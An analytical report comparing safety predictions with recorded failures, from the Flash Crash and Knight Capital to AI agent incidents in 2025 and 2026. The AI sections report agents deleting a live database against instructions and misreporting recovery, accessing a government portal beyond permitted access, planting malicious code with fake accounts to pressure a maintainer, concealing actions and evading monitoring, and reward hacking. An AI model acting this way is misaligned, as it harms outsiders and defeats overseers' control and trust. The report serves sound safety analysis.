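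Four months before the Flash Crash, the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) asked the public whether fast traders' orders were "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed." The same paragraph asked whether these firms might instead make quoted prices fairly stable, so it didn't predict either outcome. The SEC also noted that stock markets had operated smoothly during the 2008 financial crisis, and asked whether this meant that systemic risk was already under control.

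The paper was more definite about two other dangers. The first was that many firms with similar or connected strategies could lose money at the same time, which could cause large price swings and financial distress. The Flash Crash resembled this, but fast traders in the futures market stopped absorbing sales because they already held as much as they wanted, not because they had lost money. The SEC also described traders who place and cancel many orders to "spoof" other firms' algorithms into buying or selling, which is close to what Sarao did. But it expected the tactic to do the most harm in rarely traded stocks, whereas Sarao used it in the E-mini, the US stock index product with the highest dollar volume.

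The paper as a whole had little effect. In December 2013, SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar complained that the agency had "effectively abandoned" it, according to Flanagan (2014) in *Equity Market Structure Review Takes Shape*.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment*, a short letter published in March 2010, came closest to describing an interaction between trading programs. It pointed out that automated programs sometimes trade with each other, so a wrong price from one could affect another's strategy. But this was a single sentence in a letter about errors inside individual firms, and it assumed that something goes wrong first. In May, no program had to make a mistake for the trouble to start.

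Together, these documents predicted the kind of crash that occurred and many of its parts, but none describes how a volume target and rapid trading among intermediaries would reinforce each other.

The controls had a similar gap. The Brady report had recommended circuit breakers, which are automatic price limits or trading halts, and US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988. These did not trigger on May 6 because the Dow fell at most a little over 9 percent, and the lowest threshold was 10 percent. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading. The halts were designed for a broad market decline over hours, and no coordinated pause existed for a single stock that lost nearly all its value in minutes.

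### The market access rule

On January 13, 2010, before the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed the rule that Knight later broke. Langton (2010) reported the proposal that day in *SEC initiates review of market structure issues*. The agency wanted to stop some brokers from letting customers send orders straight to an exchange without passing the broker's safety checks. Customers liked skipping the checks because they took time.

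The Chicago Fed letter describes earlier incidents that informed the proposal. In 2002 a trader at the investment bank Bear Stearns entered a sell order for $4 billion instead of $4 million. In 2007 a Morgan Stanley trader overlooked that a tool multiplied every order by 1,000, and bought $875 million of shares before the bank canceled the rest of a $10.8 billion order. The broker MF Global lost $141.5 million to a rogue trader in 2008, after removing trading limits to make its system faster.

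Trading software had already failed in similar ways. In 2003 a US trading firm became insolvent in 16 seconds when an employee who didn't work with algorithms switched one on, and the firm took 47 minutes to realize it. In 2007 a Credit Suisse trader changed an algorithm's settings, and it sent the New York Stock Exchange 600,000 messages in 20 minutes. The letter warned that the industry had probably not yet seen how large and fast such errors could become.

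The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 14, 2011. The rule covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers'. A broker must have automatic controls that block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. It also needs controls against erroneous orders, including mispriced or oversized orders, apparent duplicates, and too many orders in a short period. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

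### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began in SMARS, an order router that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

SMARS contained code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The feature originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in the program. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was complete, but Knight didn't notice because it never retested the feature.

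In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers intended to replace the Power Peg code with new code, and they reused the flag, an order setting, that had once turned Power Peg on. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on its eight SMARS servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

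At about 8:01 a.m. on the day of the launch, before trading opened at 9:30, Knight's system began sending staff emails, 97 in all, that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. A reader might not have understood the danger at once, but an error about a feature the firm had abandoned nine years earlier would have been a good reason to ask what was wrong.

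When the market opened, the eighth server received customer orders with the reused flag and began to send child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not send this information to SMARS. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS made more than 4 million trades for 212 customer orders, an average of about 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 per second.

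Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Suspecting the new code was reasonable because it was the latest change, but removing it activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10 percent.

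### Why Knight's review missed the router

Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, so they couldn't stop an error that began inside it. Knight also limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the limit didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were.

The unwanted shares went into an internal account with a position limit of $2 million. Knight's total unwanted positions eventually grew to more than 3,000 times that limit. Exceeding it didn't automatically stop the orders, because Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent them. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

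An automatic firm-wide limit on positions would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Its positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute. At that pace, a limit of, for example, $500 million would have stopped its system in about three and a half minutes. The loss might then have been roughly $35 million, assuming it grew in proportion to the positions. Knight already had a similar control in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded a loss limit.

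Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they were sufficient. The SEC found that this review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering how SMARS might malfunction or what would happen if it did. Later reviews had the same gap, and employees disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

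FMEA starts from the ways each component could fail, so it can find hazards that a list of existing controls is likely to miss. For an order router, one of the first failures listed would be sending too many orders. An analyst could have listed it without knowing about Power Peg, and the rule already mentioned duplicate orders and bursts of erroneous ones.

Knight also had its own warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices at Monday's market open and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

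Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the order gives the regulator's side. The firm was probably less unusual than the order makes it seem. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes interviews at trading firms, brokers and exchanges. Every exchange and two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. One firm had a second incident because someone introduced a bug while fixing the cause of the first. Most of the firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time, and some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges' checks.

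The Chicago Fed listed controls that might have contained Knight's loss, including a cap on the number of orders sent in a given period, limits on positions and losses, and a "kill switch" to stop trading. It published the list two months after the failure, but the market access rule had required some of these controls since 2011.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule. The firm had lost almost 40 times as much in the failure, so it already had a strong financial reason to prevent it. A larger fine would probably have changed less than a review of how the router could fail.

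### Which controls have worked since

US exchanges began pausing trading in individual stocks in June 2010, at first when a price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. These pauses gave little protection against Knight's error because they did not operate in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, and many of the affected stocks never moved that far. A price-based pause protects investors from absurd prices, but it doesn't detect when a firm is buying thousands of times more than it intended.

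In 2013 the exchanges replaced the pauses with moving price bands and barred stocks from trading outside them. They also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. That halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes and then resumed without a repeat of the penny prices of 2010. Prices kept falling on some of those days, but a halt is meant to give buyers time to respond, not to prevent declines caused by bad news.

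The bands for individual stocks did less well on August 24, 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like stocks. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With so many securities paused at different moments, they couldn't do this reliably, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. A control that works for one stock can cause problems when applied to hundreds of linked securities at once.

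Controls inside firms have also improved but still have gaps. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field, creating an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's financial regulators, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm meant to sell the shares in pieces over the day. It sold $1.4 billion across European markets before the trader canceled the order, and share prices briefly fell in several countries.

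The trader saw a warning window containing 711 messages, but it showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss all the messages at once. Citigroup had no control that would have rejected the entire order. In 2024 the regulators fined the bank about £62 million.

The outcome could still have been much worse. The automatic blocks stopped more than half of the order, and the algorithm traded slowly enough to give the trader time to notice the mistake. The warnings had no effect, which fits the US military's low ranking of warnings as a control. Twelve years earlier, the Chicago Fed had described a very similar error, in which a Morgan Stanley order was multiplied.

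### The five questions

For the Flash Crash:

1. *Did anyone foresee the failure?* In kind, yes. The Brady report described selling that ignored price, its spread from futures to stocks and the disappearance of buyers. Nobody had publicly described the feedback between a volume target and fast traders.

2. *Who foresaw it?* A presidential task force and academic economists, with more tentative warnings from the SEC and the Chicago Fed.

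3. *Did the developer's own analysis contain it?* The crash had no single developer. Any analysis of the selling algorithm by the fund company or its broker is not public, and neither firm could have tested how every other program would react.

4. *How severe and how likely did that analysis rate it?* No rating is public. By using volume as its only guide, the seller in effect assumed that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers.

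5. *Which control did the developer assign to it, and did the control hold?* The fund company's algorithm had no price limit. The futures exchange's five-second pause worked, the market-wide halts did not trigger, and the stock exchanges lacked a coordinated pause for individual stocks.

For Knight Capital:

1. *Did anyone foresee the failure?* In kind, and quite specifically. The market access rule required controls against bursts of erroneous and duplicate orders, and a firm had already gone bankrupt because someone activated an algorithm by accident. No document from before the failure describes the sequence of old code, a moved counter and a missed server.

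2. *Who foresaw it?* The SEC and the Chicago Fed. Knight's own loss in 2011 had also shown that its systems could trade on bad instructions.

3. *Did the developer's own analysis contain it?* No. The SEC found that Knight's reviews never considered a malfunction in SMARS.

4. *How severe and how likely did that analysis rate it?* Knight gave it no rating, because it had not identified the hazard.

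5. *Which control did the developer assign to it, and did the control hold?* Knight assigned none to the router's output. It relied on checks earlier in the process, which the error bypassed, and on staff watching a screen, who saw the positions growing but did not stop the system in time.

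## AI agents that caused harm or broke rules, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent can fail in far more ways than Knight's order router, which could fail in only a few, most obviously by sending too many orders. The agent's developer gives it a task and some tools, such as a web browser or access to a computer's files, and a language model picks each step. The same agent may edit a database in one session and send messages to strangers in the next, so an engineer can't simply go through its parts and list how each could fail.

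In 2016, before today's AI agents existed, AI researchers published a list of likely accidents. Developers now release system cards and risk reports, which describe what a new model can do and how it might cause harm. We can compare these documents with three incidents from 2025 and 2026. The first happened to a customer. The other two happened while a company or a government institute was training or testing models, though the agents reached real computers and, in one case, real people.

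### The 2016 list

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Dario Amodei worked at Google at the time and now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper lists five problems and illustrates them with a fictional office-cleaning robot:

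- *Negative side effects:* the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- *Reward hacking:* the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight:* people can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional checks what it may throw away.
- *Safe exploration:* while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
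- *Distributional shift:* methods the robot learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

The explanation of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" applies most directly to agents. If designers reward a system only for finishing its task, they implicitly treat everything else as unimportant, and they can't list in advance everything it should avoid damaging. Amodei and colleagues correctly expected these problems to grow as AI systems became more autonomous and worked in more complex surroundings. But their list of problems names no particular system or situation, so it could match many different accidents.

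### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures. For safe exploration, they chose the Uber crash in Tempe and the Tesla crash near Williston, because both companies were using public roads to improve unfinished software. Both cases had a safeguard, but Uber's managers rarely checked the video of their operators, and the Tesla driver was not ready to take over.

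The example for oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system relied on medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help doctors. The project ended before any doctor trusted the system with patients.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that real failures rarely come from a technical malfunction alone. They blame poor engineering practice and how organizations and users deal with a system, causes that the 2016 list mostly leaves out. The evidence from Tempe supports them, because Uber had removed or neglected several protections. But they overstate their case by saying the NTSB's official cause was Uber's safety culture, when it was the operator's inattention. Watson is also a weak example of an accident, because nobody used it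 on patients.

The bigger gap in the criticism is that it doesn't cover reward hacking or distributional shift. Reward hacking may be the item on the list that matters most for agents, since Anthropic now suspects that reward hacking during training contributed to its agents' misconduct.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. According to his posts on X, he had told the agent to make no more changes. It deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also reported that he could not restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

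Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically separate the database an agent works on from the live one. Software teams had kept development and live databases apart for decades, because human programmers also delete things by mistake. Lemkin's instruction to stop was a procedural control, which the US military ranks as the weakest kind. Replit added a design change, which ranks higher, only after the instruction had failed.

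This incident fits the 2016 list better than the other two do, since the agent destroyed a database much as the list's hypothetical robot broke a vase. It fits the organizational account equally well, because Replit had given the agent the access it needed to delete live data. Replit does not appear to have published a risk report on the agent beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers had considered the hazard.

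Anthropic later measured a similar hazard in its own models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 system card, reports that in a test of destructive actions on live systems, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2 percent and Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent. The results come from test scenarios, not everyday use, but they suggest that the problem was still common in some models after Lemkin's experience.

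### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune. In one case, on June 18, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into nonpublic parts of a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's national health insurance program.

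Accounts differ on what the OpenAI model did in the Medicare portal. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in September. OpenAI and Albanese both said there was no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

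OpenAI took about two months to notice its agent's activity and nearly four more weeks to tell anyone, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation records, a review prompted by a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. On September 10, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public government inbox. Government staff read the email the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22.

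Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable." OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before disclosing the breach, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. As with Cruise's reports to regulators, the delay was itself a safety problem. Until it heard from OpenAI, the agency presumably had no reason to fix the weakness the model had used.

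OpenAI had described a milder version of this failure two years earlier. Its system card for the o1 models, published in September 2024, covers a hacking test in which the target program failed to start. The model found a management tool that the testers had left open by mistake and used it to get the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless, but noted that the model had gained extra access to reach its goal when the intended route was closed. OpenAI had therefore foreseen this general kind of failure, in which an agent exceeds its permitted access to finish a task. Unlike the 2026 model, which reached a foreign government's system, the 2024 model stayed within OpenAI's own test system.

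Outsiders know about most of these cases only because OpenAI published them, and it hasn't always been the first to do so. In September 2026, after a news report about a German site, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). In spring 2026, OpenAI's staff failed for weeks to notice a group of models straying from a cybersecurity test, according to a Washington Post report listed in the AI Incident Database. The count of 19 cases therefore depends on what OpenAI noticed and chose to disclose.

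### The UK test that reached a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests the abilities and risks of new AI models. In July 2026 it was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also turned off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers don't get the models without those filters.

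UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Nine of those 10 runs used Claude Mythos 5, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had run Claude Mythos 5 a total of 43 times.

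In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The agents' actions began on July 25. On July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute published its findings a week later, whereas OpenAI had taken much longer to tell Australia.

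The institute admits in its report that it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and that it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going outside the exercise. Some agents went outside it even with correct instructions, so the mistake explains only part of the behavior.

The institute had considered the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and accepted it, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. An agent's risk can change with each new model, even if the test stays the same. Tesla's regulator made a similar mistake when it judged long distractions uncommon for a small fleet and kept that judgment as the fleet grew.

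### Did the model mistake the maintainer for part of the test?

Mythos 5's written reasoning described the people it targeted as characters in the exercise. If mistaking real people for characters was reasonable, better instructions might have prevented the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks regularly replace their record of earlier work with a shorter summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps, while a simulator made up the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

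Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 facts added. When the researchers also inserted a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The extra information changed the model's answers much more than its actions, so a safety test consisting only of questions could easily have missed the hazard.

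Every clearly invalid inference the researchers found in Mythos 5's reasoning supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning," meaning reasoning biased toward whatever lets the model continue with its task. The evidence comes largely from text that the models produced, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't independently verify it.

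Eight models went through 100 simulated hacking exercises built to test whether the July attack was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The rate was 32 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1 percent or less for the other four. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Newer Claude models more often cited harm or the limits of the exercise.

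Anthropic called the July conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its analysis. Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often recognize a safety test. The possibility of such a test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of the simulated runs, and much more often in the reasoning of newer Claude models.

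The institute's caution seems right to me. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave differently in ordinary work, and nobody has yet established whether the good behavior came from recognizing the test or would have happened anyway.

### What the risk reports had said

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same series, on April 7, less than four months before the UK test. Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far, meaning the most reliable at acting as intended. It also warned that the model could "sometimes employ concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success," and that its hacking skill made it better at getting around restrictions.

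That is a good general description of what Mythos 5 did in July, when it faced an obstacle and its hacking ability gave it a way around. Anthropic itself made the connection in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August. It attributed the behavior to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task, and said that earlier system cards had described both.

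The April report rated the risk of significant harm from such actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models," as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. That rating was little help to outside testers deciding whether to connect an agent to the internet. The July test doesn't refute the rating, since it involved a different model and caused no known harm.

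Anthropic had also looked for the hazard mostly in the wrong place, by expanding its monitoring of the agents its own staff used. "What this work missed was evaluations," the company wrote in August, especially those run by outside organizations. Such behavior is most likely to appear in evaluations because testers deliberately remove a model's safeguards, give it difficult tasks and repeat them many times.

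UK AISI had concentrated on a different failure, in which a model works against its users. In earlier tests, it found that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not sabotage AI safety research unprompted. In July, Mythos 5 harmed the interests of strangers while working on the task its users had set.

A closer warning came from real use in February 2026, when an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib who had rejected its code. Anthropic (2026) described this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision and called it a real-world warning sign. The incident involved no malicious code or fake accounts. But by July, anyone planning to give agents open internet access had a public example of an agent trying to pressure someone.

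On July 30, Anthropic also reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during an outside partner's tests, and it later reported a fourth. In all four, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts for more cases and found none as serious.

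In its first account, Anthropic stressed that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. A post on the forum LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, argued that this defense needs more care when a model's reasoning is biased toward finishing the task. The UK experiments support this argument, at least for Mythos 5. Still, the false instructions made these four cases harder to judge than the attack on the software project.

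### A technical or an organizational failure?

The July incident required both a badly behaved agent and an organization that gave it internet access. If the institute had blocked that access, Mythos 5 could have produced the same malicious code, but no stranger would have received it. A different model in the same setup might not have attacked at all, since the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no such actions in their 44 runs.

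Replit's agent ignored an instruction, and Replit had given it permission to delete live data. OpenAI's model went beyond its permitted access, and OpenAI took two months to notice. OpenAI and UK AISI have also reported agents that concealed their actions or weakened safety monitoring.

This differs from most of the earlier cases. Uber's car and Boeing's software followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could trace the behavior to a particular design decision. Nobody at Anthropic wrote a rule telling Mythos 5 to create fake accounts. The 2016 list correctly treated the learned behavior of AI systems as a separate hazard, which a reader relying only on Raji and Dobbe's account would miss.

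But organizations also shape what a model learns. Anthropic trains models by having them attempt tasks in simulated settings and rewarding success. If a model can pass a task by cheating, training may reward the cheating. By spring 2026, the company was producing these settings faster than it could check them. It stopped making changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the settings. In some cases, automated checks had flagged a faulty setting and a human reviewer had wrongly dismissed the warning.

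To measure the effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 settings where it could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The company's released models did not misbehave as badly. This is evidence that reward hacking in training can lead to much worse conduct later, though Anthropic doesn't claim it was the only cause of the real incidents. If the link is real, the technical problem from 2016 reached Mythos 5 partly through an overloaded review process, the kind of failure Raji and Dobbe described.

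For now, organizations know much better how to restrict an agent's access than how to train out this behavior. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. By October the institute had tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

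The July failure had also become the basis for a pre-release test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new model attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors. The result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. But the paper describes in detail what a similar agent could do with open internet access.

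### Agents that influence one another

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run many together, where one agent might copy another's cheating.

Testing agents one at a time can miss this. Suppose an agent working alone cheats 1 percent of the time (an invented figure). A tester would probably consider that a good result. But if 200 such agents start work independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If the others then copy it, the group's rate can rise far above 1 percent. As with Waymo's stalled cars, it is hard to predict how a whole fleet will behave from the rate measured for one unit.

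That example is hypothetical, but real agents have influenced one another without their operators planning it. In the UK test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found and used them. The institute had meant the runs to be separate trials, but because of this contact, the nine Mythos 5 runs with misconduct are not independent evidence of how often the model misbehaves.

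### The five questions

1. *Did anyone foresee the failure?* In kind, yes. The 2016 list covers harmful side effects, and later system cards described models that work around obstacles in harmful ways. No public document from before July 2026 describes a test agent that plants malicious code in a stranger's project and invents people to vouch for it.

2. *Who foresaw it?* Academic and industry researchers first, then the developers themselves. Anthropic's warning in April 2026 was the most specific. Raji and Dobbe foresaw the organizational side in general terms.

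3. *Did the developer's own analysis contain it?* For Anthropic, it contained the behavior but largely missed outside testing as the place where it would do damage. OpenAI had recorded a similar but harmless episode in 2024. Replit's analysis, if it made one, is not public.

4. *How severe and how likely did that analysis rate it?* Anthropic rated the overall risk of significant harm from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions as very low. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not update that judgment in time. Neither Replit nor OpenAI is known to have published a rating for the failure it had.

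5. *Which control did the developer assign to it, and did the control hold?* Lemkin's instruction to stop changing things failed, and Replit had not separated the live database from the agent's. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review two months later. UK AISI relied mainly on the models' training to keep them within the exercise, and that failed in 10 of 122 runs. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code was not one of the institute's controls.

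## How often predictions match recorded failures across many systems

A handful of well-known accidents can't show how often predictions succeed. A fair test needs predictions written before the failures, a list of failures collected independently of the predictions, and a clear rule for what counts as a match. Each of the large studies lacks at least one of these, but together they give a rough idea of how often predictions match failures.

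### What developers, researchers and the news emphasize

The broadest comparison covers AI models of every type. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card describes what a model is for and where it may fail. The team used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards, which came to 2,863 distinct risks after duplicates were removed. They compared all the mentions, including duplicates, with 967 risks named by researchers, from a repository at MIT, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

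The table breaks each source down into seven categories. For researchers, the combined figure in the first two rows is the total minus the other five categories.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | about 40% with the next row | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | (see above) | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
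| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, and those two categories cover just over half of the recorded incidents. Both groups gave too little weight to malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 percent of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts underrate such harms because the harms depend on how people choose to use a model.

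The study also reports that researchers' main concerns account for fewer than 15 percent of incidents, but this figure understates how well their concerns matched the incidents. It covers only privacy, socioeconomic harm and overreliance, the three categories that researchers emphasized more than the news did, which together make up 37 percent of the researchers' list. Malicious use, which the figure leaves out, makes up 17 percent of the list, almost as much as socioeconomic harm.

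Only 9,668 of the developers' cards, about 2 percent, contained any real information about risks. Most of the others had no risk section, and nearly 53,000 had the template's prompt for one but no answer. Of the risk sections that did exist, 96 percent were exact copies of another. The developers' figures in the comparison include those copies, so a warning written once for a popular model may be counted hundreds of times.

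The study also doesn't test whether experts saw particular failures coming. The cards date from July 2024 or earlier and the incidents run to January 2025, so many of the incidents happened before anyone wrote the matching warning. The comparison shows only whether experts worry about the kinds of harm that make the news.

### What news reports and automatic sorting distort

The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, who are more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than an office where people slowly lose their skills. Slow harms are also hard to date and to attribute to one system. A low share of incidents involving employment or overreliance is therefore weak evidence that researchers worry too much about these harms. Rao and colleagues describe the researchers' attention to them as forward-looking.

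Incident counts are also unreliable. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and describes these figures as far too low, partly because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent. Another research team combined three databases, one of which gathers news reports automatically, and found about 9,000 incidents since 2016. The rise from 2023 to 2025 may reflect more harm, more AI in use or more reporting, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

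Sorting with a language model adds errors. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the MIT list, which people had sorted by hand, it chose the same category 83 percent of the time. Its most common mistake was labeling a risk as malicious use when people had labeled it something else, which it did for 32 of the 967 risks, or about 3 percent. Rao and colleagues used the human labels for the MIT list but GPT-4o's labels for the incidents. If GPT-4o made the same mistake as often with incidents, that could explain more than half of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use, but not the 18-point gap between developers and incidents.

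Each incident also receives only one of the seven labels. A Tesla that hits a truck while its driver looks at a phone could count as system failure or as overreliance, and either label leaves out the other cause. This may be one reason overreliance accounts for only 2 percent of incidents.

### Warnings dated before the incident

Company filings provide a better test because they are dated. Companies registered with the SEC must tell investors about risks that matter to the business. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed beforehand, using 24 types of risk. In 45 percent of cases, at least one company had already disclosed the type of risk that led to the incident.

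Companies had disclosed the type of risk in earlier filings for 62 percent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 1 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The main reason for this gap is probably that companies write the filings for investors. A company may leave out a hazard it knows about because it expects no cost to itself, so a missing warning doesn't prove that the company failed to foresee the harm.

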